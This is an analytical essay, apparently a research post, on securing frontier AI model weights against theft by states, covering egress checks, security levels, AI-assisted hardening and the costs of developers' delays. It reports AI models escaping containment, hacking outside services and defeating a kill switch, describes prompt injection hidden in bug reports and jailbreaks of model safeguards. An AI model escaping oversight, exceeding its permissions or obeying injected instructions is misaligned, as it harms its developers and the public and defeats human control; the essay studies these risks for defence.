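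Commercial systems may also give thieves more room to hide stolen data in a model's answers than the test machines did. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, its answers diverged at about 5% of the points they compared. For an open Llama model running on the researchers' own machines, the figure was only 0.2%.

Checking answers for hidden data takes fairly little compute. A model can read a finished answer in one pass, typically three to ten times as efficiently as it could write it, and the server needs to check only a sample. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

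A 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft of weights from the product with a billion users from two and a half days to 500, or from six hours to 50 days with RAND's allowance. The checker is the only measure here that gives a mass-market product protection close to that of a research cluster. Combining it with compression would not multiply the two gains, because the checker limits how much a thief can hide in each token and compressing the text leaves the number of tokens unchanged. But a compressed connection with a low cap would still slow the thief if the checker failed.

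The slowdown depends on several conditions that a developer would have to meet. The log must record every outgoing message, and nobody may be able to alter it. Each message must answer a real request. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the checking server will examine or influence the random numbers behind them, and must have no side channel, such as the timing of replies. The checking server must also be uncompromised, even though the thief is assumed to be skilled enough to have taken over the server next to it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checker almost entirely cut off from other machines, or having independent teams run several checkers.

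The check does not cover stolen disks, uploads from a developer's laptop or distillation. It also detects hidden data without blocking it, so the developer has to hold messages until they pass the check or have people ready to act when it flags one.

### How long hardening takes

Some of these measures take weeks and others take years. RAND gave no timetable, but wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that parts of the work might take years. SL3 calls for a security team of roughly two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. SL4 calls for about 100 people and may mean changing how data centres are set up. RAND generally advises getting one level working well before paying for the next, but a developer that needs several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early.

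In April 2025 Dean forecast that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months in either America or China. The forecast assumed a top-priority government effort, prompted in America partly by a Chinese theft, and AI systems that had become better than people at cybersecurity. It is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of what a company could do alone.

Dean also reports anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents mostly thought that companies would need government help to reach SL5, and they agreed somewhat that it would take top-priority help and more than six months. That estimate fits three years as well as it fits 12 months. They agreed much more strongly that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

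Other estimates are longer. In May 2025 Thiergart's task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, by spring 2028, although she thought the industry needed it within one to two. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety policies, estimated at least a couple of years, because going faster would probably be prohibitively expensive. Its author based this on conversations with security specialists and did not claim to know the details. None of these estimates includes a separate date for SL4, but Thiergart said that only SL5 requires industry and government to coordinate, so a company could presumably reach SL4 by itself.

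The companies' published plans in 2025 fell well short of SL5. AI Lab Watch found that Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for AI that does nearly all AI research, and lower levels before that. OpenAI's "High" standard was too vague to rate confidently but seemed to be SL2 or slightly better, and OpenAI had not yet defined the standard above it. Anthropic planned eventually to protect its weights from states but had not specified how. All three policies allowed the company to do less if a competitor went ahead without similar protections, so a leader that waits for its rivals to harden first could wait a long time.

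Dean's forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well. He expected American companies to stay at SL2 through 2025 and reach SL3 in 2026, mainly by restricting high-bandwidth connections out of their data centres. At least one company introduced such restrictions sooner than he expected. Anthropic reported in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, that it already had preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, a two-person rule for access to weights and more than 100 security controls overall. Anthropic acknowledged in the accompanying report that the first version would almost certainly have flaws.

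Reaching SL3 took longer than introducing a bandwidth limit. At the end of 2026, outside assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, about eighteen months after Anthropic had introduced the limit, which Dean saw as the main challenge. The insider problem probably explains the delay, because a bandwidth limit does not control who may approve a copy or enter the data centre.

If a government effort on the scale Dean imagined began now and took the 12 months he estimated, it would reach SL5 at the end of 2027. If a rival needs eight months to catch up with the leader, a 12-month programme that starts when the leader's model is finished ends four months after the rival has caught up, so it can protect only later models.

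For the model the leader already has, when a measure takes effect matters about as much as how strong it is. Suppose h is 0.5 and the leader can halve it without delaying anything else. Halving it after one month adds about 25 days of exclusive use, but halving it after six months adds only half a day, because there is a 95% chance that the weights will already have been stolen. A poorly secured leader should begin with whatever it can finish in weeks, such as a bandwidth cap on its research clusters, even if a slower project would eventually protect it better.

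## Using AI to strengthen security

A leader can also use its own model to make its systems more secure. A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws will find some that attackers' weaker tools miss, and the leader can fix them before those tools improve. Much of this work is in software, so it can start as soon as the model exists, when a poorly secured leader needs protection most. The benefit depends on how long attackers take to get an equally good tool and how quickly the leader can fix the flaws it finds.

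Anthropic tried this on a large scale in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic offered the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In late September, less than six months after the programme began, the same paper reported that similarly capable models had arrived.

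### How long the head start lasts

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including attackers, gives a rough idea of how long the head start is. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares the two on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. In October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

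In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two slightly older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and by this measure they had less time in 2026.

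The gap in general ability is shorter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. If hacking ability follows general ability, the head start could shrink to about three months. Z.ai has shown that a developer can quickly improve a model's hacking ability without training a new model from scratch. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model, so all of its gains came from further training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

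The size of the gap also depends on the skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In that benchmark, a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to make the software crash. The best models score so close to the maximum that a near-tie is weak evidence of equal skill. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can take a flaw towards full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

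With a six-month gap, the leader's tool can complete hacking tasks about twice as long as the attackers' tools can, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The study also found that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months.

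Attackers can make up a difference of that size by spending more. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the measured rate. The leader can raise its budget too, but it has to search everything it runs. A state that wants one company's weights can concentrate its spending on a few promising routes.

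Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for a state's tools. An intelligence agency may have a better private model or may get past the safeguards on a closed one, which would shorten its target's head start. A leader that uses its model internally before releasing it has a longer head start than the published gaps, which compare only released models.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

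AI-assisted repair involves finding a flaw, confirming that it is real, writing a fix that does not break anything else, and installing the fix on every affected machine. Most of the evidence that AI speeds up this work concerns the first two steps.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence on the first two. At 21 notable organisations, recorded flaws rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April, when Glasswing began, and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the newest models had done a year's worth of simulated break-ins in under three weeks.

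Epoch AI is not convinced that a better model explains the surge. Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so participants may have found more flaws because they searched harder. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If older models can find most flaws given enough money, the leader's head start in finding them is smaller than the six- or seven-month gap suggests.

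Mythos Preview made a clearer advance in building exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Using about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This skill helps defenders confirm flaws, because an exploit proves that a flaw is real. Two Glasswing participants, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first.

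Fixing security flaws still depends heavily on people, and their workload is growing. Glasswing participants alone found more than 10,000 flaws, and Z.ai has published a list of another 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the number of recorded flaws to take a long time to level off. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that security teams who respond to attacks were under strain in October.

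Finding more flaws adds little security when engineers can't fix them as fast as they are found. If a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and the leader's engineers can fix 100, a model that finds 2,000 only adds to the backlog. The leader would gain more by having the model work out which flaws could let an attacker reach the weights, so that engineers can fix those first.

Engineers can also save time with fixes that cover a whole family of flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* gives a formula for a simple case in which each round of testing picks one flaw at random from an unchanging list and may pick one that engineers have already repaired. With 1,000 flaws and a separate fix for each, repairing all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into ten equal families and one fix covers a whole family, the average drops to about 29 rounds.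 Both figures assume that every fix works and that no later update undoes it, so engineers would need to rerun the old attacks after each change.

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it at risk. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the AI model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An AI leader that finds a flaw first can protect its own machines by installing a fix before anyone publishes one, but if only the supplier can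 change the software, the leader has to wait for the supplier's fix.

### From public software to the weights

Nearly all of this evidence concerns publicly available software, such as Firefox, curl and the open-source projects in Z.ai's ledger. Most of the Glasswing participants were securing their own products. The result closest to evidence about weights comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing power to AI companies. AWS reported to Anthropic's programme that Mythos Preview had helped it strengthen code in some of its best-tested environments, but Epoch AI does not report whether any of those environments hold weights. None of these results measures how much harder any model's weights have become to steal.

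Repairing public software still helps, because a thief often starts with a browser, a laptop or an operating system. In the earlier example, network intrusion accounted for 0.30 of the leader's total h of 0.50. If AI-assisted repair halved the network part, h would fall to 0.35 and E would rise from 1.96 to 2.7 months. Removing the network part completely would raise E to only 4 months, because bribing an employee does not require a software flaw.

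The leader may do better at finding flaws in its internal code than the public results suggest. Its model can read the source code and the settings of every server, while an outside attacker has to steal or infer them. The internal code has also had fewer outside reviewers than curl, so more flaws may remain.

### When attackers respond

Attackers may try harder or try something else when the leader improves its defences. Two theoretical economic models from 2026 include this response, and their results support caution for different reasons. Neither model uses data on real attacks.

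In *Defensive Sufficiency*, the defender commits first to a rate of finding flaws, m, and a rate of repairing the damage after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. It gives up if the product m × μ reaches a threshold, θ, which rises with the value of access and the attacker's skill at searching, and falls with the cost of searching. Below the threshold, the chance that the attacker gets in through a given opening is

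1 − √(mμ/θ)

In the model's illustrative baseline, m and μ are both 1 and θ is 4, so the chance of a break-in is 50%. Suppose AI doubles the defender's speed at finding flaws, or at both finding and repairing them, and later doubles the attacker's skill at searching, which doubles θ. The formula then gives these chances.

| What AI does for the defender | While only the defender has the AI | After the attacker has it too |
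|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 65% |
| Doubles the rate of finding | 29% | 50% |
| Doubles the rates of finding and repair | 0% | 29% |

A defender that uses AI only to find flaws faster loses its security gain once attackers speed up by as much. It is still more secure than a defender without AI, whose security has declined. To stay more secure than it was at the start, it also has to fix flaws faster.

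The temporary gain is valuable to a leader that expects early theft. Suppose one opening appears each month and attackers have a 50% chance of breaking in through it, so h is 0.5. With a catch-up time of 8 months, cutting that chance to 29% from the first day raises E from 1.96 months to 3.1. If attackers get the same tool after six months and h returns to 0.5, E falls by only about a day. But if the leader takes two months to start finding flaws faster, E is only 2.3 months. Such a leader should therefore worry more about how soon it can start using the tool than about when attackers will get it.

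The model's treatment of repair does not fit weight theft very well. It assumes the attacker gains something every day access lasts, as a spy reading a company's email would. A weight thief gains almost nothing until the copy is complete, and after that the leader cannot undo the theft by cutting off the thief's access.

Whether a thief gets the weights therefore depends on whether the leader ends the break-in before the thief finishes copying. If break-ins last 30 days on average and are equally likely to end on any day, a thief who needs 60 days has a 14% chance of finishing, while one who needs two and a half days has a 92% chance. The thief could improve these odds by breaking in again later and continuing the copy. Even so, AI that detects and ends break-ins faster helps a leader with a tight egress limit far more than a leader without one.

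θ also rises with the value an attacker places on access. If a state values access 100 times as much, θ is 100 times as high, and the defender would have to both find and repair vulnerabilities ten times as fast to compensate. Deterring a state completely looks unrealistic, but the leader can still lower the state's chance of success.

*The Adversarial Discount* is more pessimistic about AI defences. An attacker's AI strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning what its detectors miss, so more defence can raise the attacker's return. Testing one's own systems with AI only partly solves this problem. Attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that keeps the service running and is compatible with the rest of the system.

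A stronger defence can raise the attacker's return on using AI if that AI erodes the defence quickly enough, but a sufficiently strong defence lowers the return. Suppose the attacker's AI erodes the defence at twice the rate at which it strengthens attacks, and that the chance of a breach is 50% when neither side uses AI. With these invented inputs, a defence that cuts the chance to 30% raises the attacker's return on its first unit of AI by 80%. A defence that cuts the chance to 10% returns it to its original level, and any stronger defence reduces it further. If the attacker's AI could not erode the defence at all, any strengthening of the defence would lower the return.

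In this model, the contest eventually settles at the same point whether the defender invests early or late. A defender that waits suffers more breaches, but the harm is temporary in the model. A leader with an eight-month lead would lose it for good if one theft succeeded during those months, so the model's long-run result is little reassurance.

The model's results are more encouraging for companies with many places to attack. If a fixed team of analysts has to watch ten places separately, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times as large as it would be with one. If the defender can apply half of what it learns at each place to the others, the advantage is only 1.8 times as large. Most of the tenfold penalty comes from the assumption that analysts' attention is limited. AI monitors that can watch a tenth place as closely as the first would remove that limit, so the leader's AI may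 be more useful for monitoring than for finding more flaws.

Even a strong defence mostly changes how states attack. Model weights are valuable enough that a state facing good monitoring would switch to simpler attacks that leave fewer traces. *The Adversarial Discount* counts this as a partial success because those attacks are less powerful. But bribing one employee may be both simple and powerful, and a leader that secures only its networks could push a state towards bribery.

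### What AI cannot speed up

Several hardening measures require work that AI can do little to speed up. AI can check a chip design for mistakes, but a factory still needs months to make the chip. Isolated clusters need separate rooms and cables, which builders have to install. Vetting staff means interviewing people and waiting for records, and cooperation with a government depends on officials, budgets and sometimes new laws.

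Suppose a hardening programme takes 12 months, including four months of software work, and AI makes that work ten times as fast. If the tasks must be done in sequence, the programme still takes 8.4 months. If the software work was already running alongside eight months or more of construction, AI saves no time. Dean's 12-month forecast for reaching SL5 already assumed very capable AI help. If the leader had a head start of six to seven months, attackers would have an equally good AI tool when the leader was about halfway through.

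Some delays are deliberate, such as RAND's 24-hour wait for code changes at SL4. A model that writes a hundred fixes a day gives engineers a reason to skip that wait or to approve changes without reading them. If they did, the leader would fix flaws faster but make it easier for an intruder to add new ones.

### The same tools in an attacker's hands

The strongest evidence of progress in AI hacking is in skills that thieves need to steal weights. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which resemble the route a thief would take from an employee's laptop to the machines that hold the weights. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack, which no other model had done, in three of ten attempts.

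Attackers have begun to use such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3 has safeguards against misuse, but Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison calls for some caution. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, English-speaking allies that include the US and the UK, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with them that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning users.

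Repeated attempts are cheap. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so even an SL2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for more than 200 runs. The simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these attempts would succeed less often against a well-monitored cluster. They would be a greater threat to a company that relies on nobody noticing its weak points.

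If attackers' tools improve and a leader does not strengthen its security, its theft lag shortens. In the earlier example, a rise in h from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the leader's exclusive use by 1.1 months. A leader that uses AI to hold h at 0.05 keeps that time, although its security seems no better than before. AI-assisted hardening may therefore be worthwhile even when the measured risk of theft does not fall, and the leader should compare that risk with what it would have been without the hardening.

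Restricting a model also weakens defence. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai argues open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. The leader's clusters run software that some of these people maintain, so keeping the model from them slows repairs to that software. But releasing the model gives attackers the same tool earlier. Sharing it with selected maintainers and funding engineers to write fixes seems better than either extreme.

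AI agents that strengthen security can also weaken it. An agent that searches for flaws needs to read code and documents, and one that fixes them needs permission to make changes. *Defensive Sufficiency* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a document so that an AI system follows them while carrying out a harmless request. An attacker could put such instructions in a bug report that a repair agent reads. If that agent could change the code on every server, one successful attack might compromise them all, which would be worse than most of the flaws the agent was meant to fix.

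The leader can reduce this risk by having one agent search a copy of the code for flaws, on machines with no connection to the weights, and having another write fixes that it can't install. These restrictions limit what a misled agent can do, but people must then approve and install each fix, which is the slowest part of the process.

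## What hardening costs the leader

Hardening takes time, engineers and computing power that the leader would otherwise put into its next model. In the clearest public example, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. It expects to start in January, at least six weeks late, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

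### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic began moving staff to security work months before it delayed a model. Starting in April, it reassigned about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and some pretraining researchers switched to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

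Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. A thief inside such a cluster has to find or open an approved route to send the weights elsewhere. Researchers lose some time too, since they need an exception whenever their work depends on an outside service.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that along with the November delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees out of pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running finished models). They will work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, joining dozens of colleagues who had already moved. It is unclear how many will work on protecting weights, and pretraining researchers are not security specialists.

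Some of the hardening work is replacing other companies' software with Anthropic's own code (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Anthropic can fix its own code without waiting for a supplier, and fewer outsiders can tamper with it. But its engineers have to write and maintain software they used to get ready-made, and new code has its own flaws.

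Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given the small gaps between developers. By his figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China, and about half of the lead over another American company if "a few months" means three. Most of the commercial cost of hardening therefore comes from American competitors, although the most likely state thief is China.

This difference can put a company's interests in conflict with its country's. In the earlier example, six weeks of hardening raised exclusive use from 1.96 to 3.2 months for a poorly secured leader that was eight months ahead. If the same leader is only three months ahead of its nearest competitor, hardening lowers its exclusive use from 1.55 to 1.25 months. A company that thinks mainly about its American competitors could reasonably decide not to harden, even if hardening would benefit its country.

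### Weeks of training, days of capability and months of lead

The six-week delay affects only the start of pretraining for one model. In the meantime, Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas, improving existing models and using those models to write code. When pretraining begins in January, it can use whatever they have learned since November. Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

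*Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate of the six-week delay's effect on AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so in the model continued research makes up for almost all of the delay. Amodei's "far from all" can still be right, because he may have meant the next AI model, while the forecast concerns a later point in AI development.

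In the same model, another of Anthropic's commitments has a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Continuing this practice would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effect is larger because the wait applies to every new model and keeps researchers from using their best new tool, while a late pretraining run happens once and leaves them with the tools they already have.

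When deciding about hardening, a leader should count how many weeks or months its rival gains on it at the level of ability the leader wants to exploit. Neither the six weeks nor the two to three days is automatically a loss of lead. A leader that wants to sell its next model loses up to six weeks, minus any time that research recovers. One that cares most about reaching the dangerous capabilities in the forecast before its rival may lose only a few days.

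The delay can also slow the rival. If the rival relies partly on distilling the leader's models, it has to wait six more weeks for the new model's outputs, so the lead shrinks by less than six weeks.

These differences are large enough to change the decision. The leader with a hazard of 0.05 lost exclusive time by hardening because the full six weeks came off its lead. If research recovered more than about two and a half of those weeks, and hardening still halved the hazard, the leader would gain exclusive time. Security work done during the delay also protects the models the leader already has, which the calculation leaves out.

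### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after a model escaped the environment meant to contain it. In July, its models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause that followed to preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety rules.

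For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release while it strengthened and tested its research systems. After that, its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The September pause followed a more limited escape. On 20 September an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch then failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The two pauses total about three and a half weeks, but each covered only part of OpenAI's work, so it probably lost less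 than that from its lead.

In October OpenAI banned live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and a campaign in which the company's strongest models attacked the boundaries of those environments. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to seal a program off from the computer it runs on. They also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. By November OpenAI had added an automatic stop for any job whose model reaches the internet, and a way to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

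OpenAI designed these measures to contain its models, and they protect the weights partly as a by-product. An offline cluster stops an intruder from uploading the weights as well as a model from escaping. A thief could also have used the gap in DNS filtering, because hackers have long smuggled data out of networks by hiding it in the domain names they look up. Containment also limits what a hijacked or disobedient model can do for a thief.

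Thieves can still reach the weights by other routes, such as stolen disks and the copies that serve customers. A thief who copies the file directly doesn't need the model to write anything, so halting its output in 35 seconds would not stop the copy. Therefore, only some of what OpenAI spent on its pauses counts as spending on weight protection. Anthropic's delay comes closer to being only for weight protection, although it also served alignment, and Amodei did not say how much of the six weeks went to each.

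### The running costs

Unlike a pause such as Anthropic's, many security measures slow every model that comes after them. OpenAI's new controls, for example, added about 20% to the computing power needed for parts of its training, Fortune reported in August. If a developer has a fixed number of chips, the affected training takes about 20% longer. A six-month training programme would take about five weeks longer if the controls applied to all of it, or about 12 days longer if they applied to a third of it.

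OpenAI wrote that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This was a general judgement, and it covered containment as well as preventing theft. If security work slowed research by 10% and the rival kept its pace, the leader would lose as much of its lead over 15 months as it would from a six-week pause. A leader with good security should watch this gradual loss closely, because such a leader depends on the later months of its lead.

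Restricting who may use a model can also slow a developer's research. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on a frontier model that Anthropic held back from full internal deployment while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Limiting access gives a thief fewer accounts to take over, but it also leaves more researchers working with an older model, at a company where AI already accounts for much of the acceleration in progress. A developer could lose more research this way than by spending money on security staff.

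Money looks like a smaller obstacle than the time of people who could otherwise be improving the next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. If each of the roughly 250 people in Anthropic's two largest staff moves cost $1 million a year, the total would be $250 million a year, or about 0.3% of that amount.

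Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay either, as its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. The company had been listed for less than two weeks and other news may have moved the price, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. But it weakens the argument that announcing a delay is too financially damaging for a listed company.

Stronger security may also require government help, which could give officials more influence over the company. At SL5 this help is probably unavoidable, and a government that vets staff or supplies intelligence can attach conditions or withdraw its support. But the US government already has considerable power over AI companies without such an arrangement. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* describes how the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Friday evening in 2026, citing a way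 around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the reason was weak, since older models could easily find the same software flaws. Anthropic could not have avoided that shutdown by refusing help with security, so accepting such help may give the government less additional influence than it first appears.

### Too little, or too much to do alone

Many critics think Anthropic is giving up far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humans lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, the 14-day wait gives humanity at most 84 extra days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

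These critics are mainly worried about losing control of AI. A delay that is far too short for that problem may still help against theft, because within weeks a developer can cap a cluster's outgoing data or let fewer people copy the weights. Six weeks is indeed very little time to build protection against the strongest states, about an eighth of the 12 months in Dean's fairly optimistic forecast for going from SL3 to SL5. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing at the companies, even after their pauses.

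Security experts also call for more investment and more government oversight, according to Mehta's account of the Financial Times story on the two companies' defences. The case for both is fairly strong. The companies are still about as vulnerable to state attackers as Anthropic says, the sums look small compared with what they can raise, and a company three months ahead of its competitor has less reason to want hardening than its country does.

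The opposite objection is that a company that delays alone loses ground to less careful ones. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier promise to pause if it could not make a model safe. Its new policy, quoted in Futurism, warned that if one developer stopped, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* replied that when Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, it meant "will not".

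The risk of theft from competitors strengthens the objection in one respect. Suppose Anthropic reaches SL4 while a competitor three months behind stays at SL3. A Chinese intelligence agency can steal the competitor's model instead, which brings China to within three months of the best American model. Anthropic's hardening would then protect only those three months of the American lead. If the competitor overtakes Anthropic during the delay caused by hardening, the best American model is the less protected one, and the hardening has done nothing for the national lead.

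Companies that harden together avoid much of this. If two American companies both delay for six weeks, the gap between them stays the same, and only their lead over China shrinks. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, so something like this may already be happening. Amodei wants legislation that would block more capable models until safety and security improve to match. This would turn a voluntary delay into a shared one.

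Whether America can accept the delay from hardening depends on how far it leads China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. That is right if the weights would otherwise be stolen early, but the objection to delay is stronger if they are already fairly safe.

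### What the six weeks bought

Nobody has published a figure for how much Anthropic's six-week delay reduced the risk of theft, and the work continues until January. The reduction needed to justify the delay depends heavily on how high the hazard was beforehand. For a leader that is eight months ahead and loses the full six weeks of that lead, a hazard of 0.2 would have to fall by about 18%, and a hazard of 0.1 by almost half.

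How much lead Anthropic lost to the delay is also unknown. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. If the first commenter's suspicion were correct, Anthropic would have given up less than six weeks of lead for any security it gained in that time.

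Outside tests could settle part of the question. According to Deutscher, Amodei has proposed that auditors use simulated attacks to check how well developers protect their weights. A team could attack the same systems before and after a hardening programme and record how often it reached the weights, how long it took and whether anyone noticed. The team would need many attempts, because if six of ten attacks succeeded before the programme and three of ten after it, chance alone could produce an improvement that large more than one time in ten.

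Such tests estimate the odds that one attack succeeds. To turn those odds into a monthly hazard, a developer also has to know how often capable states try, which intelligence agencies are better placed to find out.

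## Staff, sites and partners with access

Wide deployment can raise the risk of theft because more data centres hold the weights, more people maintain those data centres, and more AI agents work on the company's systems. The increase depends more on where the model runs than on how many people use it, because new customers can share an existing copy unless they insist on running the model in their own buildings, which requires new copies.

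### Which kinds of deployment create copies

Customers who rent access over the internet send text to the leader's servers and get text back, so the weights never leave those servers. A thief who steals a customer's access key can use the model but cannot copy its weights. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, the developer of Grok, in July 2025. Such a leak may help with distillation, but it does not expose the weights.

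Heavy demand creates more copies of the model, because each group of chips that answers customers needs the whole model in memory. The product described earlier, with a billion users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day, must produce a trillion tokens a day. If one group of chips produces 10,000 tokens a second (a figure invented for illustration), the leader needs about 1,200 copies running around the clock, and more at busy hours. The research-only service with 5,000 staff would need only one copy.

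Internal deployment therefore adds few copies, but it puts the newest model, the one a thief most wants, within reach of people and agents on the company's own network. As AI Frontiers points out, a rival that waits for a public release before stealing a model will always be some months behind. Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model stronger than its released ones and no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

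When a partner hosts the model, the weights are in a building that the partner controls. The leader may rent the machines and run its own software on them, or the partner may run the model and sell access to its own customers. In both cases, the partner's technicians can touch the hardware.

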